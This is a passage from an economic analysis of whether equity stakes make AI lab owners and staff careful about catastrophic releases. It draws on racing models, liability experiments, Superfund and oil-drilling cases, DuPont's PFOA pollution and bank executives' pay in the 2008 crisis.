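
*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms deciding when to stop developing a technology that may destroy them both. A firm continues as long as a little more progress raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it brings. For small steps this is the same as our break-even rule, since a firm would accept about a 1% risk for a step that adds 1% to profits. Rivalry increases the percentage gain in profits because progress also wins customers from the other firm. In one numerical example, two equally advanced firms may tolerate nearly three times as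 much danger before stopping as they would if they always split the market evenly.

If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop by that point. If they find out slowly enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm strongly suspects that its rival would never stop. It can therefore be dangerous for firms to know how capable a rival is, but valuable for them to be able to check that it has stopped.

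This fits what the heads of two labs have said. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

A second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), better supports the argument for caution. Its two firms care only about profits, which a disaster would end permanently. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and the danger begins when AI capabilities get ahead of it. When the danger is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer stable, and the leading firm can profitably pause until safety catches up, without government involvement. When the danger is moderate, the firms may settle into either racing or restraint, and when it is low, they race.

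The prospect of losing the company can restrain competing firms even if they care about nothing else. But restraint fails when the danger at any moment is low compared with the profits, and in this model a low but persistent danger eventually leads to disaster. Restraint is also harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond.

The 50% figure may exaggerate the pressure from rivals, since it assumes that they behave the same way whatever the company does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common picture of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. One of its objections is that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If releasing now provoked our company's rival, so that even a successful release left the company worth $1.2 trillion instead of $1.8 trillion, the owners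 would break even at 25%.

People may also react to rivals more strongly than to the odds. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. The paper attributes unsafe choices partly to the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not just to participants' taste for risk. A simulated race can't show how strong these pressures are inside a real company, but the result suggests that changing how staff feel about financial risk would solve only part of the problem.

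### Disagreement about the risk itself

Someone has to estimate the actual risk before a break-even risk can guide a decision. Two researchers with identical shares may both break even at a 4.4% risk. If one thinks a release carries a 1% risk and the other thinks 10%, the first would expect to gain from the release and the second would expect to lose. We can't use their equity to determine which estimate is right.

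Equity may even end up with the people who see the least danger, because staff who expect a disaster have a reason to sell their shares or leave, while those who think the danger is exaggerated have a reason to stay and keep theirs. Jensen and Meckling discuss an older suggestion that companies sell bonds to pessimists and shares to optimists. They argue that in a perfect market this sorting wouldn't affect a company's value, but it could still affect how careful its shareholders are.

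These disagreements are more dangerous when there are several companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome for everyone. Suppose the true risk of a release is 20%, which our owners would refuse if they knew it. If five companies could each make the release, and each independently has a one-in-five chance of underestimating the risk badly enough to go ahead, the chance that at least one does is 67%. There may be many more than five developers. The paper cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

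Shares give owners a reason to find out what the risk is if the answer could change their decision. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 2% or 30%. The average is 16%, just under their threshold of 16.7%, so they would release without more information. A test that revealed the true figure would let them release at 2% and wait at 30%. That would raise the average value of the company by $120 billion, so they should be willing to pay a great deal for it. If the risk were either 2% or 10%, however, they would release whatever the result, and the value of their shares would give them no reason to pay for the test. In the pandemic case, society should refuse the release at either figure.

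## Experiments on whether pay changes risk-taking

The break-even risks calculated so far assume that people follow their financial incentives. Laboratory experiments can test this by giving people real money and changing how much of a loss they bear. People generally respond in the direction the theory predicts, but much less strongly.

### When others share the loss

Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013), in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*, ran an experiment with 112 undergraduates in Magdeburg, Germany, who earned about €15 to €17 on average. In each of ten rounds, a student received €1.50 and faced a possible loss of €1. She could spend up to 50 cents on preventing the loss. Each cent lowered its probability by two percentage points, so spending 50 cents eliminated the risk.

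Half of the students played a version in which they bore all of their own losses. Each cent spent on prevention then saved two cents on average, so a student did best financially by spending all 50 cents. Every student played a version in which groups of four split their losses equally. Each cent then saved the student who spent it only half a cent on average, so she did best financially by spending nothing, even though the group still gained from prevention.

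Students spent 88% of the maximum when they bore the whole loss and 57% when they shared it. Sharing the loss made them less careful, but they were still far more careful than the theory predicts. Students who caused a loss tended to spend more in the next round, which Füllbrunn and Neugebauer interpret as a sense of responsibility towards the group.

This restraint weakened over time. The proportion of students in the sharing groups who spent nothing rose from 10% in the first round to 30% in the last, and students tended to spend less after the rest of their group had suffered larger losses. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer point to a similar delay in Grossman's 1992 study of American savings banks. Banks that had just gained deposit insurance took less risk than uninsured banks at first, but more after about five years. AI lab staff might likewise feel responsible for the public at first, but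 less so after watching rivals cut corners.

The students still bore a quarter of each loss they caused. In the pandemic example, the company's owners bear $1.8 trillion of a $101.8 trillion loss, which is less than 2%.

### Harm to strangers

The Magdeburg students shared losses with people who also shared theirs, but most victims of an AI disaster would be outsiders. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) tested a closer case, in which one person could ruin another who had no say.

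The experiment began with 192 students in Jena, Germany. The 180 who did best at a set of sums went on to the main part, where each had an endowment of 40 tokens, worth about €6.70. In every round, each student had a 5% chance of causing an accident that would wipe out another participant's endowment, and could pay one token to cut that chance to 1%. A third of the students owed nothing after an accident. Another third faced strict liability and had to compensate the victim as far as their tokens allowed. The rest faced a negligence rule and had to pay only if they hadn't bought the precaution in that round.

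The table compares the results of both experiments with what we'd expect from people who are concerned only with their own money. "Care" means the share of the maximum that students spent in Magdeburg, and how often they bought the precaution in Jena.

| Who bears the loss | Care predicted | Care observed |
|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg: the student who causes it | 100% | 88% |
| Magdeburg: a group of four, equally | 0% | 57% |
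| Jena: the victim | 0% | 50% |
| Jena: the student, under strict liability | 100% | 66% |
| Jena: the student, if negligent | 100% | 70% |

The Jena experiment resembles our comparison of two engineers. A student with no liability is like the engineer paid in cash, whose savings survive the accident, while strict liability puts the student's own money at risk, as shares would. Students with no liability bought the precaution in half of their choices, and strict liability raised that share by 16 percentage points. Some of the careful choices made without liability were probably random. After allowing for mistakes, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 41% of students with no liability preferred to pay for safety, compared with 63% under strict liability.

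Liability seems to have had the most effect on students who described themselves as more selfish. Without liability, they bought the precaution less often than other students, but with liability this difference disappeared. This supports the argument that a financial stake encourages caution, because it may restrain people who are not restrained by concern for others.

However, the students' only gain from taking a risk was the token they saved. Shares in an AI company also rise after a successful release, which gives staff who hold them a reason to take risks.

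The experiment also varied the size of the harm. Some victims had 30 tokens, which the student could always repay, and others had 50, which she never could. Under strict liability, students bought the precaution 68% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second, a difference small enough to be chance. Shavell's theory predicts no difference here, because the precaution was so cheap that anyone with at least 25 tokens gained on average by buying it, and every student had at least 35. The theory predicts too little care in cases like the pandemic example, where the harm is more than fifty times the company's value. The Jena result doesn't show whether people take less care in such cases, because the harm was always less than one and a half times the student's wealth.

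Legal duties may affect behaviour even when the financial penalty is too weak to deter anyone. *Laws and Norms* reports an experiment in which participants could profit from actions that might harm strangers, sometimes with enforcement so weak that those actions were still profitable. It concludes that liability rules strengthen concern for others, and that strict liability probably does so more than negligence. If this carries over to companies, making AI labs legally responsible for harm they could never pay for might achieve more than we calculated.

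### Wishful thinking

People who bear only part of a loss may also underestimate how likely it is. In *Risk Taking Under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, subjects were more optimistic about the same investment, and put more money into it, when its failure could harm others. The paper's explanation is that people want to take the gamble and still think well of themselves, so they persuade themselves that it will succeed.

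Wishful thinking could undo the caution that comes from fear of loss. The researcher with $50 million in unsold shares breaks even on a release at a 4.4% risk of catastrophe. If the true risk is 6% but wishful thinking lowers her estimate to 3%, she will expect to gain from a release that she would have opposed had she estimated the risk correctly.

The evidence that shifting losses onto others distorts people's judgement of risk is mixed. Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019) also found in a series of experiments that limited liability makes investors take more risk, but it didn't change what they believed about the risk. So we can be more confident that shifting losses onto others encourages gambling than that it distorts judgement.

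### Students with shares and options

Unlike these experiments, the one in *Risk Taking of Executives under Different Incentive Contracts* (Lefebvre and Vieider, 2013) paid people in shares. The participants were not executives but 96 students in Lyon with an average age of 22. Each student ran an imaginary company worth €100 and chose between a steady investment and a volatile one in each of 15 rounds. The volatile investment was always worse on average. Choosing it every time would have left the company's expected final value almost 30 percentage points lower than always choosing the steady one.

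Half the students held a tenth of their company's shares, worth €10 at the start, and couldn't sell them until the end. The others received five options every round, with an exercise price equal to the current share price. Students with shares chose the volatile investment 38% of the time, compared with 49% for students with options.

Nearly all of this difference came from students whose options were underwater, meaning that the share price had fallen below the exercise price. Students gambled 72% of the time when all their earlier options were underwater, compared with 29% when all of them were in profit. This fits Carpenter's theoretical result that options encourage the most risk when they are nearly worthless. Part of the gap may also exist because students who liked gambling were probably more likely to end up with a fallen share price.

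The 38% counts against the argument for caution, because these students reduced the expected value of their own shares by gambling. The ones who gambled most tended to overrate small chances of a large gain, or to prefer a probable loss to a certain but smaller one. Shares did restrain gambling somewhat, though. Students who held them gambled less when the volatile investment was much worse than the steady one, while the size of that gap had no clear effect on students with options.

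Someone with $50 million in unsold shares may be far more careful than a student who can afford to gamble €10 for fun, so we can't use these percentages to estimate how often AI lab staff would gamble.

### Chief executives who receive more options

Real executives have much more to lose, but their companies don't grant options at random. A board that wants to take more risks may therefore grant more options, which could make it look as if the options caused the risk-taking.

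Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoided this problem by using the timing of grants at American companies between 1992 and 2010. Some companies keep the dollar value of the chief executive's yearly options fixed for about two years, and typically raise it when the next cycle starts. If earlier cycles began in 1990 and 1992, we'd expect another in 1994, whatever risks the company faces that year. Other companies fix the number of options, so the yearly grant becomes more valuable when share prices rise across the industry. Shue and Townsend compared these with the fixed-value companies, whose grants don't change in value when share prices rise.

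The two methods gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's share price (the size of its swings) by 2.8% to 4.2%. A share price that typically moved by 30% in a year would then move by about 31%.

Theory alone couldn't settle whether options make executives take more risk or less. At these companies, the extra reward for large swings in the share price outweighed executives' fear of them. But most of the added volatility came from borrowing, while the effect on investment was modest and generally too small to distinguish from chance. More debt makes a share price swing more even if the company sells the same products. Borrowing heavily wouldn't make an AI lab's model more dangerous, though it would leave the lab's owners with less to lose by releasing a dangerous one. Shue and Townsend also found suggestive evidence of a larger effect in finance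 and high technology, where executives may have more ways to change a company's risk.

Volatility is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. If a company released a model with a 1% chance of causing a pandemic, its share price could rise smoothly until the pandemic began.

### When ruin becomes more likely

*CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk* (Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn, 2013) examines a risk closer to catastrophe. The companies in the study had used a chemical for some time before scientists found that it causes cancer. The discovery exposed the companies to lawsuits from workers and to stricter regulation. A typical legal bill would be about 5% of a company's assets, enough to make the median company's probability of financial distress 30 times higher.

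Boards quickly made new pay depend less on the share price, because shareholders now wanted fewer risky projects and boards had less need to encourage them. Chief executives also exercised more of their options soon after the discovery, to reduce their own exposure. The argument that equity encourages caution depends on people having large stakes when the danger is greatest, but here the danger led both boards and executives to cut those stakes.

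They couldn't do so quickly, partly because of vesting. An executive's total holdings took three to five years to become much less exposed to the company's fortunes. Gormley and colleagues used this delay to compare how executives with different pay responded in the first three years. The variance of the share price, which is volatility squared, rose by about 60% at affected companies. The rise was about one and a half times as large where the payoff from the executive's holdings was one standard deviation more convex than average. Those executives cut debt and research spending less, built up less cash, and were less likely to buy companies in other lines of business.

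So options weakened executives' response to a real threat of ruin. On this evidence, a lab that wants its leaders to react to danger should pay them in ordinary shares rather than options. An earlier draft, *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk-Taking* (2011), also reported that pay tied closely to the share price reduced the incentive to take risks after the discovery. That finding would directly support the argument for caution, but it deserves less weight because the abstract of the 2013 version doesn't repeat it.

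The executives were protecting their companies by holding more cash and less debt, which helps a company survive lawsuits but doesn't undo workers' past exposure to the chemical. An AI company worried about liability could likewise raise more capital and still release the same model.

The companies also learned about the danger from outside scientists, and after that the danger was hard to deny. Staff at an AI lab may have to decide while the evidence is still disputed, when wishful thinking is much easier.

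### Shares compared with cash

None of these studies compares people who hold shares with people who hold the same amount in cash, which is the comparison that matters most for AI labs. An experiment could do so fairly cheaply. Half the subjects would hold €20 in cash and half would hold shares worth €20. Each would decide whether to go ahead with a project that would raise the value of the shares to €24 if it succeeded, but make them worthless and take money from strangers if it failed. The break-even risk for subjects with shares would again be 16.7%, or lower if they feared losses.

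Even a clear result would apply best to people who can decide for themselves how much risk a company takes. The two studies of real companies cover chief executives, who have a lot of influence over how much a company borrows or spends on research. An engineer's shares are more likely to affect smaller choices, such as whether to report a worrying test result or spend another week checking it, and neither study covered such choices.

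## What happened when owners became more or less liable

The stakes in laboratory experiments are small, and companies choose how to pay their own executives. Changes in liability law avoid both problems, because lawmakers and judges have sometimes changed how much owners lose when a company fails. If limited liability weakens caution, owners should take more risk when the law protects them more and less when it protects them less.

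The argument for caution and the objection about limited liability both assume that people take more care when they have more to lose. We can test that assumption on real companies whose owners became more or less liable. But most of these changes affected what owners could lose beyond their investment, so they don't show whether someone paid in shares would take more care than a colleague paid in cash.

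### Bank shareholders who owed extra

Shareholders in many American banks could once lose more than they had invested. Under double liability, someone whose share had a face value of $100 might have to pay up to another $100 towards the bank's debts, as the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* explains. (The face value is the official value a company gives a share when issuing it, which can differ from the market price.)

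*Shareholder liability and bank failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Some states gave bank shareholders ordinary limited liability, while others made them liable for more. The rate of distress was 29% higher among banks with limited liability. For example, if 20 in every 100 banks with extra liability had become distressed, about 26 in every 100 with limited liability would have.

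The main worry is that neighbouring states differed in other ways, such as how badly the Depression hit local farms. Nationally regulated banks can be used to check this because they followed the same rules in every state. If local conditions explained the gap, national banks should have done worse in the limited-liability states too. The result held in this comparison, and *Shareholder liability and bank failure* also reports that other state regulations and the kinds of bank that chose state regulation don't explain the result.

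Part of the gap in distress may reflect rescues rather than careful lending, though, because shareholders who would owe money after a failure also had more reason to rescue a struggling bank.

Extra liability for shareholders can also make a bank's lenders worry less about losses. Two older studies, by Macey and Miller in 1992 and Grossman in 2001, found that banks with double liability borrowed more relative to their capital. According to a summary of their explanation quoted on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, creditors had less to fear because they could also be repaid from the shareholders' own wealth. The extra borrowing therefore makes these banks look riskier for creditors than they were.

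Double liability may also have changed who owned the banks. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* finds that it was associated with more concentrated shareholdings. A few large owners can usually watch managers more closely than many small ones, so some of the caution may have come from better supervision.

### Bankers whose household wealth became safer

Managers have more influence over a company's risks than most shareholders do. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bank managers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when new laws changed who owned a married couple's property. Under the old rules, a husband's creditors could often take wealth that his wife had brought to the marriage. The new laws protected her property, but only if the couple married after the laws took effect. Two managers in the same state could therefore have different amounts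 to lose, depending on when they married.

Banks whose managers married after a law was passed borrowed more relative to their capital, delayed admitting losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

Managers who married later were probably younger on average, and younger men may have been bolder or less experienced. But Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among bankers whose liability had fallen the most, presumably those with the wealthiest wives, and age alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

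This is the closest historical parallel to AI lab leaders selling some of their shares. The bankers still profited if their banks did well, but part of their families' wealth was now safe if the banks failed. In our earlier example, selling $30 million of shares raised a researcher's break-even risk from 4.4% to 13.2%. The parallel isn't exact, because selling shares also reduces what she gains from success, whereas the marriage laws didn't reduce a banker's potential profits.

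Greater liability might make bankers turn down good projects as well as bad ones. *For Richer, for Poorer*, a Cato Institute brief by the same three economists, describes a test of this using about 1,000 manufacturing firms from the 1870 census. Steam power was then new and required a large upfront investment. Firms were more likely to use it in counties with more banking capital, but it made no difference whether the bank presidents had married before or after a law. So the more exposed bankers don't seem to have held back steam power, although they may have turned down other useful projects.

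### Parent companies and their subsidiaries' pollution

Companies can be shareholders too. A chemical company may own a factory through a subsidiary, a separate company that it controls. If the subsidiary can't pay for the damage it causes, limited liability usually protects the parent company from having to pay.

Superfund, a 1980 American law, requires the owners and operators of toxic sites to pay for cleaning them up. For years, courts disagreed about when a parent company counted as an operator. In some regions, a parent might have to pay if it controlled its subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Elsewhere, it had to pay only if it had abused the separation between the two companies, for example to commit fraud. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that, apart from cases of abuse, a parent was liable only if it had run the polluting site itself. The ruling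 gave parents more protection in the first group of regions and changed little in the second.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used the ruling to compare factories in the two groups of regions between 1994 and 2003, including factories with the same parent. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 factories each. Where parents gained protection, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5% to 9% relative to the other factories. Among factories whose parents were listed on the stock market, it rose by about 17%.

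As Shavell's theory predicts, the companies seem to have spent less on safety, though they didn't expand the dangerous activity. Akey and Appel found no clear change in production or employment, but factories made at least 15% fewer pollution-reducing improvements to their equipment and processes.

A local boom or a change in public attitudes is unlikely to explain the increase in pollution. The ruling didn't affect factories without a parent company, and their pollution didn't rise. Air and water pollution didn't clearly change either, which fits the ruling because Superfund cleanups mainly concern the ground. The increase came from subsidiaries that were slower to pay their suppliers, which makes sense because a parent's protection from liability matters only when its subsidiary can't pay.

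The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Factories report their own emissions, and more than four-fifths of the records show no ground pollution, so the percentage depends partly on how the analysis treats those zeros. Akey and Appel still found an increase when they looked only at factories that had been polluting the ground before the ruling.

Akey and Appel found that pollution rose at companies where top executives' pay gained the most from swings in the share price, as it does with many stock options. There was no clear increase at companies where pay gained less from such swings. The effect was similar whether executives gained a lot or a little from a higher share price. So a bigger stake in the company's success didn't make executives noticeably more or less careful, but pay that gained more from swings seems to have made them readier to use the new protection. These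 groups of companies differed in other ways too, and Akey and Appel advise caution about the comparison.

Investors may have expected the ruling to save parent companies money. Around the Supreme Court hearing, shares in the parents with the most factories in the affected regions rose about 1% relative to other parents' shares. They didn't move on the day of the decision, perhaps because investors had already guessed the result from the judges' questions.

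### Oil drillers who had to buy insurance

A small oil company can drill a well, sell the oil and go bankrupt before anyone makes it clean up. In 2001 Texas tried to prevent this with a law that required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. A careless company therefore had to pay for some of its risk in advance.

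Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, compared small drillers in Texas with large ones. Small firms should have responded more to greater liability, since bankruptcy had been protecting them from paying for a larger share of the damage they might cause. Their environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefits.

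This comparison could mislead if small and large drillers would have diverged even without the law, for instance because a change in the oil price affected them differently. Even if the law caused the whole improvement, we can't attribute all of it to drillers becoming more careful. If a reckless company closes and a careful one takes over its business, the industry becomes safer without anyone changing their behaviour.

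If more liability works mainly by driving out companies that can't afford it, it will do little to change the largest AI labs, which are most able to pay.

The Texas rules also show how hard it is to set the right amount of cover. Drillers typically provide it through bonds, which pay the state if a company abandons its wells. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* reports that the size of a bond depends on the number of wells, and that 31 companies worth more than $50 billion filed for bankruptcy in Texas in one year around the start of the pandemic. The head of a group that monitors the state regulator expected taxpayers to pay to plug the abandoned wells.

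### A company that could afford to pay

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical it used to make Teflon, around a plant in West Virginia. The company had plenty of money to pay for the harm this caused. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales 2026; working paper 2017) uses internal documents from later lawsuits to reconstruct a decision DuPont made in 1984.

By then the company knew that PFOA was toxic and built up in human blood, and it had just found the chemical in local drinking water. Executives considered whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn the waste, or carry on as before. They chose to carry on, and more than doubled production.

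| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from continuing to use PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Harm to the health of 70,000 nearby residents | at least $369 million |
| Fines and settlements DuPont eventually paid | about $100 million |
| Cost of burning the waste | $18.8 million |

Burning the waste cost about a twentieth as much as the harm, so it was clearly worthwhile for society, but it was worthwhile for DuPont only if the chance of getting caught polluting was above about 19% (18.8 ÷ 100).

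The fines and settlements look small because they came late. They totaled roughly $1.1 billion, but DuPont paid most of that in 2017, 33 years after the decision. At the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, invested money would double about every seven and a half years, so the company could have covered the whole bill by setting aside about $100 million in 1984.

Shapira and Zingales argue that the executives probably thought their chance of getting caught was below 19%. Their best evidence comes from 1991, when the environmental regulator offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that reported risks late. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined, which suggests that companies had been hiding many risks without getting caught.

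They also point out that DuPont was caught through a series of unlikely events. For example, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took a farming family's case, and a West Virginia court had just created a new ground for suing. This argument is less convincing, because almost any real outcome looks improbable once we list the steps that led to it, and DuPont might have been caught in some other way.

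The 19% figure also assumes that burning the waste from 1984 onwards would have saved DuPont from every penalty, including those for pollution it had already released. If burning it would have avoided only half the penalties, the threshold would rise to 38% and polluting would look even more profitable. But the calculation also leaves out damage to DuPont's reputation, which would lower the threshold.

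The bigger uncertainty is whether the executives reasoned this way. No document shows them weighing the profits against the chance of getting caught, and a memo from the 1984 meeting records a consensus that low-level exposure to PFOA wasn't a health hazard. They may have persuaded themselves it was safe, as some subjects in the experiments seemed to do. But the company had already moved female workers away from the chemical after two of seven babies it was monitoring were born with defects, and it took much less care to protect the people living nearby.

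DuPont's executives also had equity, together holding about 1.5 million stock options with an average exercise price of about $41. This didn't give them enough reason to protect the company's long-term value, because the consequences of polluting came too late. DuPont paid its first fine, of only $200,000, in 1997, and the public learned about PFOA in the early 2000s. By then, everyone involved had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. An executive who sold her shares within ten years of the decision to pollute would have kept the profits and paid none of the penalties.

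The DuPont case shows that being able to pay for the damage isn't enough to make a company careful. It can't show how often this happens, because it is a single case and we know about it only because the harm came to light. In our earlier example, an AI company gained $0.3 trillion by releasing a system early and would have to pay for an accident that did $0.5 trillion of damage. Its owners broke even at a 60% chance of an accident. If they had to pay ten years later and discounted the payment at DuPont's 9.8%, its present value would be less than $0.2 trillion, and they would gain from the release even if the accident were certain.

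How soon an AI company faces a claim for damages depends on the kind of harm. A hospital chain would notice within hours if an AI agent destroyed its records. It could take years to establish that a model had helped someone design a pathogen, and the AI company would hold much of the evidence.

Liability can also discourage a company from looking for danger. When DuPont's scientists asked for money to study PFOA further in 1991, executives refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued". As we saw earlier, shares can give owners reason to pay for a safety test if the result might change their decision. But an AI lab's owners would have to weigh that benefit against the risk that the test may produce evidence that helps victims win in court.

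### The size of the harm

Owners and managers generally took more care when they had more to lose, but we can't easily say how much more care they took for each extra dollar at risk. The *Bestfoods* ruling affected a parent company only if its subsidiary went bust and left a polluted site behind. A 5% to 9% rise in pollution may therefore be a strong response to a small change in expected costs. Double liability was a much larger change, since it could double what a shareholder stood to lose.

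The companies in these cases could either pay for the harm they caused or fell short by a moderate amount. DuPont could pay its settlements out of profits. Akey and Appel mention Superfund claims of $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion and $2.1 billion against three companies that went bankrupt, so the government recovered only a fraction. For harms of this size, a few billion dollars of extra liability could close much of the gap between what owners lose and what everyone else loses.

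Extra liability would close much less of the gap for the $100 trillion pandemic. Suppose the law made our AI company's owners liable for another $1.5 trillion, the company's whole value if it delays. Their break-even risk would fall from 16.7% to 9.1%. They might become noticeably more careful, as bank shareholders seem to have done, but still accept a risk about thirty times higher than society should.

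The shareholders, bankers and drillers could all expect to be alive to pay for the harm they caused, which gave them a reason to limit it. Nobody would be left to pay for human extinction. Compulsory insurance wouldn't fix this, because an insurer that would never have to pay out for extinction has no reason to charge a company for risking it.

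## Bank executives in 2008 and ordinary employees with stock

The 2008 financial crisis is probably the closest historical test of whether a large equity stake makes the leaders of a dangerous company careful. At the end of 2006, the chief executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two American investment banks, each held about $1 billion in their own bank's shares and options. By September 2008, Bear Stearns had sold itself for a small fraction of its former value and Lehman was bankrupt. Lehman's collapse set off a worldwide panic that also hurt people who had never owned its shares.

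### Chief executives with more to lose

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) compared 95 American banks and calculated how much each chief executive would have gained at the end of 2006 from a 1% rise in the bank's share price. The median chief executive's stake was worth $35.6 million, more than eight times his annual pay, so a fall of about an eighth in the share price would have cost him about a year's pay.

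The banks whose leaders had the most to lose did somewhat worse in the crisis than other banks, though they should have done best if equity encourages caution. When one chief executive stood to gain nearly five times as much as another from the same rise in the share price, his bank's shareholders typically earned 9.6 percentage points less between July 2007 and December 2008. The result held with the investment banks excluded. Banks whose chief executives had more options didn't do worse than the others. This fits the theory that options behave more like shares when they are in profit, since only 12% of the options granted before 2007 were underwater at the end of 2006.

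However, the large stakes may have been a result of the risk-taking rather than its cause. A bank that had made money from risky mortgages had a higher share price in 2006, which made its chief executive's stake worth more. Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjusted for the bank's size and recent returns, but this may not fully solve the problem. They also found no clear link between shareholders' returns and the fraction of the bank that each chief executive owned, which doesn't grow with the share price. So the study gives no sign that equity protected the banks, and only weak evidence that it harmed them.

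The chief executives didn't sell in time either. They lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, about half of what the shares had been worth, although the median loss was only $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales in 2007 or 2008. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for hedges, contracts that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price, and found none. They conclude that the executives took risks they thought would benefit shareholders and were surprised by the result.

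### What they had already taken out

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, disputed the popular story that the crisis wiped out the wealth of the leaders of Bear Stearns and Lehman. They added up what the top five executives at each bank received from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, then subtracted the value of the executives' holdings at the start of that period.

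| Top five executives, 2000 to 2008 (in 2009 dollars) | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Holdings left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain over the period | $664 million | $413 million |

Shareholders who held on throughout lost most of their investment. Neither bank made its executives repay any bonuses. Both banks generally made executives wait five years before selling the shares they received as pay, but these executives had served so long that another old award became available to sell each year. Both executive teams sold more shares between 2000 and 2007 than they still held in 2008.

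These figures are compatible with the losses Fahlenbrach and Stulz found, because the two studies use different starting dates. Lehman's chief executive lost practically all the value of the shares he still held in 2008, which had been worth $931 million at their peak in 2007. But he had already taken out enough cash to finish about $222 million ahead of where he stood in 2000. The chief executive of Bear Stearns, who kept twice as many shares as he sold, finished only about $28 million ahead.

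Money from past sales doesn't change what an executive would gain or lose from her next decision, although it may make her less afraid of losing, as in our earlier example of selling early. Expecting to sell again later matters more. Suppose our engineer's $10 million in shares would rise to $12 million after a release, and she could sell half of them at the new price before any catastrophe happened. She would receive $6 million for certain and keep shares worth either $6 million or nothing. Even if she were indifferent to risk, her break-even risk of catastrophe would rise from 16.7% to 33.3%. If she could sell five-sixths of her shares in time, she would already have her $10 million, so she could gain money from the release but not lose any, however likely the catastrophe was.

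That calculation depends on finding buyers who don't see the danger. If they did, they wouldn't pay the higher price.

### Misjudged risk or a rational gamble

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) use "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis" for the view that pay led bank executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. The main evidence against it is that the executives kept so many shares. Bebchuk and colleagues agree that this shows the executives didn't expect a collapse in 2008. They also accept that their own figures can't show whether the incentive to take excessive risks affected anyone's decisions.

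But an executive who keeps her shares may still be gambling knowingly. If she thinks her strategy carries a 5% chance of ruin each year, she can reasonably expect to get through this year and the next. When the bank fails, her losses look the same as those of an executive who never saw the risk, so we can't infer from them whether she knew about it.

A third possibility is that a bank chief could serve his shareholders faithfully, without making a mistake or selling early, and still take risks that were terrible for lenders and taxpayers. Debt makes shareholders readier to gamble, as in our earlier example of an indebted company, and the banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study had, on average, only about $6.70 of shareholders' money for every $100 of assets. Suppose a strategy would add $1 to those assets if it worked and ruin the bank if it failed. Success would raise the shareholders' stake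 from $6.70 to $7.70, so they would break even at a 13% risk of ruin, compared with 1% if the bank had no debt. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how well executives' interests matched those of shareholders, and that match protects the public only when shareholders bear most of the harm.

Each of these explanations weakens the argument that equity encourages caution. If the executives misjudged the risk, they did so despite having huge financial stakes in their banks. Fahlenbrach and Stulz point out that they had stronger incentives than most people to understand what their banks were doing. This is a reason to doubt that owning equity will lead AI lab staff to find out how dangerous a release is. If the executives gambled rationally, their shares gave them less reason for caution than the size of their fortunes suggests.

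Bank chiefs seem not to have expected a collapse at all, whereas several heads of AI labs talk openly about catastrophe. This difference is encouraging because the lab heads' shares could influence them in a way that the bankers' shares couldn't. Still, a financial stake affects a release only if its holder recognises that this particular release is too dangerous, which is much harder than believing that AI in general is dangerous.

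### One part in 30,000

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also examined the four best-paid executives below each chief executive and found no link between their stakes and their banks' performance. Most AI lab staff have even less influence than these executives. Holderness et al. (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, warn that findings about executives' equity may not apply to ordinary employees, who differ from executives in several relevant ways.

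The researcher in our earlier example, with $50 million in a company worth $1.5 trillion, owns 1/30,000 of it. That is close to the average stake for Anthropic's staff when the company went public. She gains or loses $1 for every $30,000 she adds to or takes from the company's value.

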